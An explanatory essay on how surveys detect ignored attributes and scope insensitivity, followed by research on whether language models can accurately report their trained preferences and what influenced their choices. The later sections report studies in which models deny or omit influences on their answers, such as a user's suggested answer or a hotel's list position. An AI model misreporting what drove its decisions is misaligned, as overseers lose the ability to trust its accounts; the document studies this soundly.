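Economists often use *discrete choice surveys* to estimate what thousands of people would pay for a faster road or a cleaner bay. Each respondent sees a few options side by side, described by several attributes and a price, and picks one, then does the same with other sets of options. The researchers fit a weight to each attribute, much as Morris and colleagues did for rental homes, and divide it by the weight on price to estimate what people would pay for that attribute. If an extra square metre adds 0.3 to the value of a flat and an extra euro of monthly rent subtracts 0.02, people will pay €15 a month for another square metre.

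The calculation assumes that respondents consider every attribute in the table. Economists call ignoring one of them *attribute non-attendance*. It causes the most trouble when the ignored attribute is the price. Respondents who ignore the price pull its average weight towards zero, and dividing by this smaller weight raises the estimate of what everyone is willing to pay.

### Asking people what they ignored

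Researchers can ask respondents which attributes they ignored, or they can use the choices to estimate whether a respondent gave an attribute zero weight. Hess and Hensher (2010), in *Using conditioning on observed choices to retrieve individual-specific attribute processing strategies*, did both with data from 205 people in Sydney. Each person made 16 choices between their current driving route and two invented ones. The routes differed in time spent in free-flowing traffic, time spent in slow traffic, how much the journey time varied, running costs and tolls. After the last choice, respondents were asked which of the attributes they had ignored.

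If people had ignored an attribute in all 16 choices, its weight for them would be zero. Hess and Hensher therefore fitted one weight for those who said they had ignored the attribute and another for everyone else. All five weights for those who said they had ignored an attribute differed significantly from zero.

| Attribute | People who said they ignored it | Their average weight, compared with everyone else's | People whose choices suggested they ignored it | People in both groups |
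|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in free-flowing traffic | 26 | 95% | 32 | 6 |
| Time in slow traffic | 32 | 59% | 5 | 0 |
| Running costs | 59 | 49% | 11 | 7 |
| Tolls | 18 | 37% | 4 | 1 |
| Variation in journey time | 61 | 94% | 60 | 19 |

People who said they ignored tolls, running costs or slow traffic did give that attribute much less weight, so their claims were informative. Claims to have ignored either of the other two attributes were hardly informative. An average can also hide differences within a group. For example, the 18 people who said they ignored tolls may all have given them about a third of the usual weight, or about 11 may have ignored them completely while the other seven gave them full weight.

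To find out which people had ignored which attributes, Hess and Hensher assumed that the weight people give each attribute follows a bell curve. They fitted the curve to everybody's choices, then used Bayes' rule to work out how likely each possible weight was for a particular person, given that person's 16 choices. This gave them an estimated weight for each person and a standard deviation measuring its uncertainty. They counted someone as ignoring an attribute if the standard deviation was more than twice the size of the estimate, a cut-off they admit is rather arbitrary.

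The last two columns of the table show that the two methods agree poorly. Respondents claimed 196 times to have ignored something, and the analysis of their choices supported only 33 of those claims. If the same number of cases had been picked at random instead of by the analysis, about 26 of the claims would have been supported by chance.

Hess and Hensher suggest that the list based on choices may be more accurate. When they refitted the weights, the people on that list had weights indistinguishable from zero. But they used the same choices to draw up the list and to check it, so they were bound to find something like this. The cut-off may also put people on the list who care about an attribute but whose 16 choices happened to reveal little about it. So the disagreement shows that at least one of the two methods works poorly, but not that the respondents were usually wrong.

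Carlsson, Kataria and Lampi (2009), in *Dealing with ignored attributes in choice experiments*, also found that some people who claimed to have ignored an attribute had not done so, and seemed instead to have given it less weight. They asked Swedish citizens to value three national environmental objectives. Between 52% and 69% of respondents had considered both the environmental attributes and the cost. The environmental attributes that people most often claimed to ignore were also the ones they would pay least for. Similarly, when the tenant says that she doesn't care about the handles, she may mean that she cares about them less than about anything else on the list.

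A person can ignore an attribute to save effort and still care about it, so it helps to know the reason. Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues, in *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, asked respondents for their reasons. Some had ignored an attribute because it did not affect them, which is much better evidence about their preferences than ignoring it to finish quickly. Alemu and colleagues conclude that researchers should not routinely set the weight of an ignored attribute to zero.

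### Estimating who ignored what

Most recent studies use people's choices to estimate which attributes they ignore. Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead (2026), in *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research*, summarise several reviews of these studies. In one review of 32 articles, an average of 47% of respondents considered every attribute, 42% ignored at least one attribute other than price, and 30% ignored the price. But the share who considered every attribute ranged from 6% to 100%. Because the figures vary so widely, they probably depend on the survey and the statistical model as well as on what people care about.

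Hindsley and colleagues also reanalyse two older surveys with a simple model that sorts respondents into two groups. People in one group all give the attributes the same weights, and people in the other ignore every attribute, including the price. In a survey of 906 people about restoring the Sarasota Bay estuary in Florida, the model put about a quarter of respondents in the group that ignores everything. Allowing for this group lowered the estimated value of one new ecological park from $124 per household to $101. In a survey of 485 anglers choosing between charter fishing trips, the model put 45% in that group.

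It is hard to believe that nearly half of these anglers did not care what a trip cost or how many fish they could keep. Many people in that group may have answered carelessly. Others may have had tastes so unlike the average that the shared weights fitted their choices worse than weights of zero. Hindsley and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can mistake varied tastes for non-attendance, and Hess and Hensher warn that a group with weights fixed at zero will also include people whose weights are merely small.

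The choices also don't always help to decide between the models. *Investigating the effect of attribute nonattendance* (2025) reports that allowing for ignored attributes significantly changed estimates of what consumers would pay but did little to improve predictions of what they chose. If two models predict people's choices almost equally well, and only one of them gives some people a weight of zero for an attribute, the choices are weak evidence that the weight is zero.

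### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

People can also seem to ignore a quantity, which economists call *scope insensitivity*. The best-known example comes from research that Exxon paid for after its tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. The company expected the authorities to claim damages for harm to wildlife that most Americans would never see, and to put a price on that harm with a contingent valuation survey, which asks people what they would pay for something that isn't sold.

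Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked shoppers in Atlanta malls what they would pay to put wire nets over ponds of waste oil, where migrating waterfowl were landing and dying. Each shopper read one of three versions of the questionnaire, which differed in how many birds the nets would save. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, gives the results:

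| Birds saved | Description in the questionnaire | Average offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Much less than 1% of the population | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% of the population | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | About 2% of the population | $88 | $25 |

Desvousges had expected the survey to pass this test easily, and the result surprised him. It also impressed an expert panel that the US government had appointed to judge such surveys. In 1993 the panel recommended requiring any such survey to show that people offer more to prevent greater harm.

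The identical medians are less striking than they look, because people tend to offer round sums and the median can stay at $25 even if quite a few offers go up. The researchers also had to leave out 29% of the 1,205 responses, including those of 206 people who gave no number and may have found the question hard to answer. Still, the averages barely rise either, and there are several competing explanations for this.

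One explanation is that the offers were a symbolic gesture. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch argued in 1992 that people who answer such surveys are buying moral satisfaction. If $25 buys the feeling of having done something for the birds, it buys the same feeling whichever version of the questionnaire a shopper reads. Carson replies that economists don't need to care about motives, as long as people really would pay. That may be fair when a court is setting damages, but the motive matters for deciding whether a preference ignores the number of birds. A shopper can pay for the feeling of having helped and still prefer that 200,000 birds survive rather than 2,000, a comparison the questionnaire didn't ask her to make.

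A limited budget can explain why offers do not rise in proportion to the number of birds. A household that would give $80 to save 2,000 birds cannot usually give $8,000 to save 200,000. But budgets do not explain why the offers hardly rose at all, since half of the shoppers offered $25 or less, and most of them could presumably have found another $10. The value people place on further birds may also level off. Carson points out that economic theory predicts only that more of a good thing is worth at least as much as less of it, not how much more.

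Carson mostly blames the survey. Shoppers filled in the questionnaire on their own in a mall, and many of them were young. The percentages may have made the three versions seem more alike than the numbers of birds did. If 200,000 birds are about 2% of the population, 2,000 are about 0.02%, and anyone who went by the percentages may have thought all three programmes would save hardly any birds.

After removing the highest and lowest offers, Carson found that people offered about $8.50 more for each additional 1% of the population saved. At that rate, saving a hundred times as many birds adds about $17 to an offer of just under $50, so the shoppers responded to the number, but weakly. Removing the extremes is controversial because it lowers the average when most of the extreme offers are very large. Even with the extremes removed, the offers did not rise at every step, and Carson accepts that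 this survey, taken alone, is probably evidence of insensitivity.

David Schkade and John Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people and asked them to think aloud as they answered. The median offers in the three groups were $25, $30 and $50. Schkade and Payne found no significant difference between the groups, but their test did not account for the order of the quantities. When Carson allowed for the order, offers rose significantly, roughly doubling between 2,000 and 200,000 birds. With about 30 people in each group, neither result is very secure. The finding of no significant difference is especially weak evidence, because the researchers did not run an equivalence test.

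### Surveys that do find sensitivity

Carson lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups of people offered significantly different amounts for different quantities or programmes. At least 19 deal with things many respondents would never use, such as protection for sea turtles or distant forests. Even one of the studies Exxon paid for contains such a result. People offered an average of $29 to protect one wilderness area with about a tenth of the land in the survey, and $79 to protect all 57.

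These studies disprove the claim that people who answer such surveys always ignore quantity. They do not show that people usually respond as strongly as they should, because any statistically significant difference was enough to put a study on Carson's list. The offers for the wilderness areas rose less than threefold for about ten times as much land.

In some cases, people responded to a difference once the questionnaire was clearer. In an early version of a survey about information on toxins in fish, people would pay no more for a complete programme than for a partial one. After the researcher rewrote the survey to be easier to understand, people offered more for the complete programme. Their preferences had presumably not changed between the two versions, so the first result was not evidence that they ignored the difference.

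People may also doubt that a large programme would work. In a survey about preserving horse farms in Kentucky, respondents valued saving all the farms less than saving 75% of them, probably because they did not believe anyone could save them all. If someone offers less for a plan because she finds it implausible, her offer does not show that she prefers fewer farms. The tenant might likewise refuse to pay more for a flat with "silent, unbreakable handles" because she does not believe the advertisement.

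An average response can also look weak because it combines people who respond strongly with people who do not respond at all. In *Total Economic Valuation of Great Lakes Recreational Fisheries*, Whitehead, Howard and Cornicelli asked what people would pay to avoid a fall in the number of fish anglers catch. According to Hindsley and colleagues, their model put 31% of respondents in a group that ignored the size of the fall, 14% in one that ignored the cost, and 11% in one that ignored both. The estimated response to the size of the fall was much stronger in the model that allowed for people who ignored it than in the other models.

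Researchers were still arguing about these surveys decades after the Exxon case. In 2015 Desvousges and two colleagues published a further test of whether people's offers add up as economic theory requires. Whitehead (2024) defended a critical comment on that test, arguing that most of the "mistakes" Desvousges and his colleagues had found in the comment were standard practice.

### Showing the quantities side by side

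Each shopper in Atlanta saw only one number of birds. Someone who reads only that nets would save 2,000 birds may not know whether that is a lot. If she offers $25, and someone else who reads about 200,000 birds also offers $25, that doesn't show that either of them ignores the number. Similarly, if one group of tenants sees a flat of 60 square metres and another group sees one of 65, the two groups may offer about the same rent, but hardly anyone who saw both flats would call them equally good at the same rent.

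Kevin Boyle, who worked on the bird survey, makes a similar point in the foreword to the 2010 edition of Desvousges and colleagues' study. Shoppers can see and compare the alternatives, so answering a survey that shows only one level of damage is harder than shopping. He cites a study in which people responded more strongly to quantity when they chose between several options than when they put a price on one. Carson reports that when researchers ask the same person about several quantities, her answers almost always depend on the quantity.

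Kahneman gave this little weight, because a respondent who sees both quantities may offer more for the larger one just to be consistent, without thinking about what the extra quantity is worth. Carson answers with a survey that asked people to value three successive rises in the water level of Mono Lake in California. They put a high value on the first rise and a higher one on the second, but much less on the third, although both the water level and the cost of buying the water kept rising. The third rise would have toppled many of the lake's famous rock towers and displaced some of its wildlife. People who were merely trying to be consistent would have offered the most for the most water.

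This is good evidence that people can use a quantity when they have something to compare it with, but it does not show what they would have preferred beforehand. Someone who sees 2,000 and 200,000 side by side may realise that the number matters to her, or may decide on the spot that it should. Still, this kind of comparison is a much stricter test of whether a person's preference ignores a quantity than finding that the average answer is the same across groups who each saw one number.

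### When a number is hard to turn into a value

People may also respond weakly to a quantity they care about because it takes effort to work out what it is worth. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) describes a relevant experiment using money, which we can safely assume people want more of.

In the main version, 184 people put a value on sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes contained $25 each and ten contained nothing. Under the lottery rule, a person who got the set would receive the contents of one box, picked at random. Under the other rule, she would receive the average of all 100 boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. Oprea calls this riskless version the lottery's *mirror*. To find each person's valuation, he had them choose between the set and a series of sure amounts that rose in $1 steps. Everyone valued both the lotteries and the mirrors, in random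 order.

In experiments with lotteries, people typically value a 10% chance of $25 at more than its average payout of $2.50, and a 90% chance at less than $22.50. For losses, the pattern reverses. People also demand a large possible gain before they will accept a possible loss. Economists often attribute these findings to attitudes to risk and loss. But participants made much the same errors with mirrors, which pay the lottery's average for certain, so that valuing one at any other amount is a mistake. By Oprea's measure, the pattern for gains and losses was 97% as strong with mirrors as with lotteries, and the apparent aversion to loss was 80% as strong. People who showed these tendencies more strongly with lotteries also tended to show them more strongly with mirrors (a correlation of 0.62).

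Oprea concludes that much of the pattern arises because people find it hard to combine the contents of the boxes into one value. He found similar results with four boxes instead of 100, so difficult arithmetic does not seem to fully explain the pattern. Changing the method of asking for valuations had about four times as much effect as removing the risk.

The participants' valuations of the mirrors rose too slowly as the number of full boxes went from 10 to 90. This does not imply that they were partly indifferent to money, so a weak response need not mean a weak preference. Respondents in the bird survey may have had similar trouble turning a number into dollars, and they had no correct answer to work towards. Oprea did not test this, and his participants responded weakly to the number of full boxes instead of ignoring it.

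Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, think the experiment confused people. 75% of participants made at least one mistake on questions testing whether they understood the instructions. These people also chose clearly worse options 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. Among the other 25%, the median valuations of the mirrors did not show the pattern.

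Confusion alone could produce part of this pattern. If 30% of people answer at random between $0 and $25 and everyone else answers correctly, the average valuation will be $5.50 for a mirror worth $2.50 and $19.50 for one worth $22.50. Random answers pull the average up for low values and down for high values because there is more room for error in those directions. The median would still be correct in both cases.

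Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the average still shows the pattern among the 25%, and that the median summarizes these data poorly. His explanation remains possible, but this reply does not settle the matter, since a few confused answers can shift an average. On the research blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn adds that Oprea does not explain how complexity would lead to this particular pattern. In his *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea denies that he wanted to replace prospect theory, the best-known account of these patterns, with "complexity". He says he was offering evidence about what the theory describes.

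One side attributes the errors with mirrors to the difficulty of the task, and the other to a misunderstanding of it. Neither attributes them to what people want. A survey about handles could go wrong in either way, so it matters little for the tenant which side is right.

### Designing a survey about handles

To show that tenants ignore handles, a researcher would have to make sure that the tenants had noticed them. She could ask each tenant afterwards which handles the chosen flat had. If a tenant did not know, she could point out the difference and repeat the choice. Tenants would also have to understand how the difference affects use. They cannot judge from a photograph how a smooth round knob turns with wet hands, so it would be better to let them try it.

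The handles would have to vary widely. If the flats in the survey have only steel or brass levers, tenants' indifference between them shows nothing about stiff knobs or handles that come off. Every type of handle would also have to appear in flats with old and new kitchens and at high and low rents, so that the researcher could look at each combination separately instead of relying on one average weight. In some pairs, the flats should differ only in their handles, since otherwise a tenant who chooses by size will never have a reason to consider the handles.

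The survey should also include a small difference that tenants are known to care about, such as €5 a month in rent. If the €5 does not affect their choices either, the survey is not sensitive enough to show that they ignore handles.

Even a well-designed survey needs a lot of answers. Suppose tenants choose between flats that differ only in having steel or brass handles, and a researcher wants to show that they choose steel between 45% and 55% of the time. If the handles make no difference, she needs about 860 choices for an 80% chance of success. That is too many for one tenant, so she would have to combine answers from many people. But tenants would also choose steel half the time if half of them firmly preferred steel and the other half brass. To tell these cases apart, she could show each tenant the same pair on another day, in reverse order. Tenants with firm preferences would nearly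 always choose the same handles twice, while those who pick at random would do so only about half the time.

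## Language models with preferences set by training

Even in the best survey about handles, the researcher has no independent record of what the tenants prefer, so she cannot check their answers directly. With a language model, a program that learns to produce text from examples, she can choose the preference herself. She makes up a ranking, trains the model on choices that follow it, confirms that the model's new choices also follow it, and then asks the model to describe its preferences.

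A model is also easier to question than a tenant. It can make thousands of comparisons without getting tired, and each conversation starts from the same state, so a question about grip in one cannot influence an answer about looks in another.

### Choosing a flat as Macbeth

In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues trained two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary agents. Each agent chose between two items of one kind. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. An agent's options always differed on the same five attributes, which for the flats included floor area and ceiling height.

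Each agent had five target weights, drawn at random from −100 to 100, and chose the option with the higher weighted total. The models were given 50 choices by each agent but never the weights. Common sense was no help in guessing the weights, because an agent such as Macbeth was as likely to prefer a small flat with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings.

The models then made 50 new choices for each agent, and Plunkett and colleagues fitted the weights to those choices. In separate conversations, the models considered ten more choices for each agent and reported only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. They never stated a choice in these conversations, so they could not infer the weights from one. The researchers averaged the ten reports for each agent.

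| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights with target weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights with fitted weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Untrained model's reported weights with trained model's fitted weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reported weights with fitted weights, after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the models learned the preferences well. The next two show that the models could partly describe these preferences, and that the untrained models could not guess them. For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half.

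A third experiment used 100 new agents whose choices the models had never seen. The models had to rely on their own ideas about, say, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. Training in self-report raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini, so it also helped with preferences the researchers had not instilled. The correlations after training are not far below the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes, who had not been trained to report their weights.

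### What the correlations miss

A model could do well on this test without knowing which attributes it ignores. When weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, only about 5% fall between −5 and 5. That is roughly 25 of the 500 weights in the first experiment, too few to affect the correlation much.

A model could even do well without ever reporting a weight near zero. Suppose it answers 100 for every attribute it wants more of and −100 for every attribute it wants less of. If it always gets the direction right, its reports will correlate at about 0.87 with evenly spread weights. If it gets the direction right 93% of the time, the correlation will be about 0.74, the figure for GPT-4o after training in self-report. The models may have known much more than the direction, but the correlation alone does not show this.

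A researcher could test whether a model can report what it ignores by training it to act as 200 imaginary tenants, each choosing between flats described by eight attributes. For each tenant, she would pick four attributes at random and set their weights to zero. Some tenants would then ignore the rent and care about the handles, so the model could not use common sense to identify the ignored attributes. Some of the other weights should be small, such as 5 or 10, to test whether the model can distinguish small weights from zero.

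The training choices would have to include pairs of flats that differ only in an attribute the tenant ignores, such as the handles. Without these pairs, a weight of zero and a very small weight would lead to almost the same choices. The tenant has no reason to prefer either flat in such a pair, so the choice used for training should be decided by a coin flip.

A target weight of zero does not guarantee that the model learns to ignore the attribute. Plunkett and colleagues suspect that their models kept some of their common-sense tastes. The researcher should therefore show the trained model many pairs that differ only in their handles, in both orders and with varied kitchens and rents. With many models, she can read the probability of each answer directly, which is much more precise than counting choices. If the model has learned to ignore handles, the probability of choosing steel, averaged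 over the two orders, should be close to 50% in every context.

In new conversations, she would ask whether the handles make any difference, and record how often the model answers "no" when they don't and when they do. Suppose it answers "no" for 80% of the attributes it ignores and 10% of those that matter. If half of the attributes had a weight of zero, 89% of its denials would be correct. If only 5% did, about 30% would be correct, so a denial is much less trustworthy when most attributes matter.

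The experiment should include some tenants who like brass handles in old kitchens and dislike them equally in new ones, so their average weight for handles is zero. If the model reports that these tenants don't care about handles, its reports describe average weights rather than preferences. For other tenants, the training choices should leave out handles. If the model reports that these tenants don't care about handles, it may be treating a lack of information as indifference.

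### Introspection or a learned association

Even if a model passed this test, it might not have used introspection. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether their models did, since training on the choices may also have taught the models to give the right reports. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, explain more generally that training can change a preference and separately change the report, so that the report is accurate but does not depend on the preference. Similarly, a person trained to take risks might have memorised the sentence "I am risk-seeking" and keep repeating it after becoming cautious.

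In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky choices without describing the choices as risky. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) says that the models called themselves risk-seeking when asked, and that this required privileged access to their own internals. Betley's team was more cautious. Morris and Plunkett quote them as saying that the reports might come from introspection, or that the behaviour and the reports might be separate effects of the same training.

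Lindsey also cites a later experiment that produced the risk-seeking behaviour with only a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity. The model still described itself correctly. Lindsey takes this as evidence of an introspective mechanism, but a vector that makes a model more likely to choose risky options might also directly make it more likely to use the word "risk-seeking".

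*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter standard, under which a model knows a fact about itself by introspection only if a stronger model with the same training data would not report that fact. The instilled preferences in Plunkett's experiments probably fail this test, because anyone with Macbeth's 50 choices could estimate his weights by regression. The preferences the models already had are better candidates, though another model might guess them by common sense.

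Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical questions, such as an answer's second letter or whether they would pick the option that makes more money. They also trained a second model to predict the same features of the first model's answers. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted it correctly 36.6% of the time. When further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

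Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out internally what it would answer and then identify the relevant feature of that answer. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this would give the model privileged access, but argue that introspection in a strong sense also requires it to represent its own states. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a different objection, that a model may predict itself better than another model does simply because the two differ in their training data or in how they learn. This objection is harder to reconcile with the result after GPT-4o's behaviour changed, since the new training included no examples of self-prediction.

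Simulation would help answer the question about handles, whatever philosophers call it. A tenant who could accurately simulate choosing between two flats would learn whether the handles affected her choice. She would still have to repeat the simulation for other kitchens and other kinds of handle.

But models had no advantage when they predicted whether a hint, or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", would change their answers. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. This result is the closest to the tenant's claim, since she also says that something would not sway her.

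Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. In their experiments, models were no better at judging their own temperature (a setting that controls how random their answers are) than at judging other models' temperatures.

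Researchers can also look inside a model to see whether its reports depend on its preferences. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the Macbeth experiment with Qwen3 and Gemma 4, two families of models that allow this. The largest Qwen3 model made good choices well before it gave good reports. Early in training, its fitted weights correlated at 0.82 with the targets, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the fitted weights. Later the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report. Two smaller models made good choices throughout the later stages of training, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their fitted weights.

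Atkinson and colleagues then gave 32 new characters' preferences to two versions of the large model, one that reported accurately and one that did not. They estimated how much each part of the added training contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means an exact match and 0 means no relation. The accurate models averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. This suggests that accurate reports draw partly on the same stored information as the choices.

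It is good evidence against a complete bypass in these models as a group, though some accurate models scored low and may have reached the right answers by a separate route. But shared information is not enough for introspection in the strict sense. Someone who knows Macbeth well can use the same memories to buy him a flat and to describe his tastes, without sharing them. The new experiment also drew its weights evenly and scaled the largest to 100, so few were near zero.

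### What newer models say about their choices

More recent studies have compared models' descriptions with choices that researchers did not instil. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout decide whether patients had a disease or defer the decision. They also asked the models to rate how bad a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral would be. Combined with the models' own probabilities, these ratings matched 24% to 60% of their decisions, while values fitted to the decisions matched 61% to 82%.

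The fitted costs had an advantage because the researchers chose them to fit those decisions. The gap also varied a lot between models. For Llama, costs stated for particular cases did almost as well as fitted costs (60.4% against 61.3%), but for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning the figures were 28.0% and 82.2%. So a model can choose quite consistently and still describe its priorities badly.

Omissions from a model's explanation can be as misleading as its stated reasons. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) compares the reasons models gave for choosing hotels with what affected their choices. The two rankings of factors broadly agreed, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.85. But at most 0.7% of the reasons mentioned a hotel's position in the list, which accounted for 4.1% of the measured influence. One model mentioned brand in up to 55% of its reasons, though brand accounted for only 2.0%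 of the influence. Omitting a factor is weaker than denying that it matters, but Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also didn't mention position until somebody asked.

Fewer studies ask models directly what they ignored. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Responses?* (2025), models answering a simulated survey about heating systems listed the factors they had ignored. DeepSeek-R1's lists sometimes agreed with a statistical model of the choices. Disagreement does not prove the lists wrong, because each list described one respondent while the statistical model described the whole sample.

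In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested denials more directly. They gave eleven leading models questions with a user's suggested answer, and asked the models to name any information their answer had relied on. They then removed the suggestion and asked again four times. They counted the suggestion as influential if a model had given the suggested answer but rarely gave it without the suggestion.

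Nine of the models acknowledged only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that had influenced them. GPT-5.5 acknowledged 55%, but also reported being influenced by 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. If the two kinds of suggestion are equally common, a denial from GPT-5.5 raises the probability that the suggestion made no difference from 50% to only about 63%. A denial from GPT-5 mini, which reported being influenced by nearly every suggestion, raises it to about 55%.

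Zhou and colleagues made these reports considerably more accurate by training smaller models on their own answers, with each statement about influence corrected to match the result of the removal test. Before training, Qwen3-8B denied the influence of every suggestion that had affected its answer. After training, it missed 14% of the influential suggestions and wrongly said that 14% of the others had influenced it. By the same calculation, its denials would be right about 86% of the time. However, training on suggestions alone made the model worse at recognising the influence of other sources, such as the output of a search tool. If training in self-report is equally narrow for preferences, a model that has learned to report correctly that it ignores handles may still be wrong about whether it ignores taps.

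A suggested answer, like a stocking's position on the display, is not a feature of an outcome. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that their trained models introspect. Their method could still be adapted to handles by changing the handles in a listing instead of removing a suggestion.

### Choices that change with the wording

A model can accurately report its preferences only if it has reasonably stable ones. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then start work on the ones they chose. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones. But several models strongly favoured an option because of its position, and the researchers had to correct for this.

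Rewording the question often has little effect on the newest models in these studies. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on medical dilemmas. Paraphrasing the values at stake changed fewer than 9% of decisions on average, statistically indistinguishable from the 3% that changed when the researchers repeated the question. This does not prove that paraphrasing had no effect.

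Other changes affect models' choices more than paraphrasing does. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports that all seven models tested shifted their advice depending on whether the same odds were described as gains or losses. In a further test of three models, advice differed more often between the two descriptions than between repeated runs of the same one. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that changing the context in which a model was deployed significantly affected its decisions in 37% of comparisons, against 10% for paraphrasing. A model's report about what it ignores may therefore be true in the conversation where it gives the report but not in the setting where it makes the choice.

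Unstable answers can also make a model seem to ignore something. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates what models would pay for features such as a harbour view or a different floor. In one run, GPT-4o's estimated value for the floor was close to zero, and a researcher who had only that run might have concluded that GPT-4o ignores the floor. The study compares such runs with the results of reworded questions and describes GPT-4o's values for that feature as less robust.

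*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) argues that a model whose choice flips with the order or labels of the options is not expressing a preference. That is right if the model should have a preference between them, but a model that is indifferent between steel and brass handles still has to answer, and it may take whichever comes first. The small-improvement test can help if the researcher discounts each flat in turn. If the model takes the first flat even when the second is discounted, but readily takes cheaper flats in other comparisons, the order is affecting its choice too much for the test to show anything about the handles.
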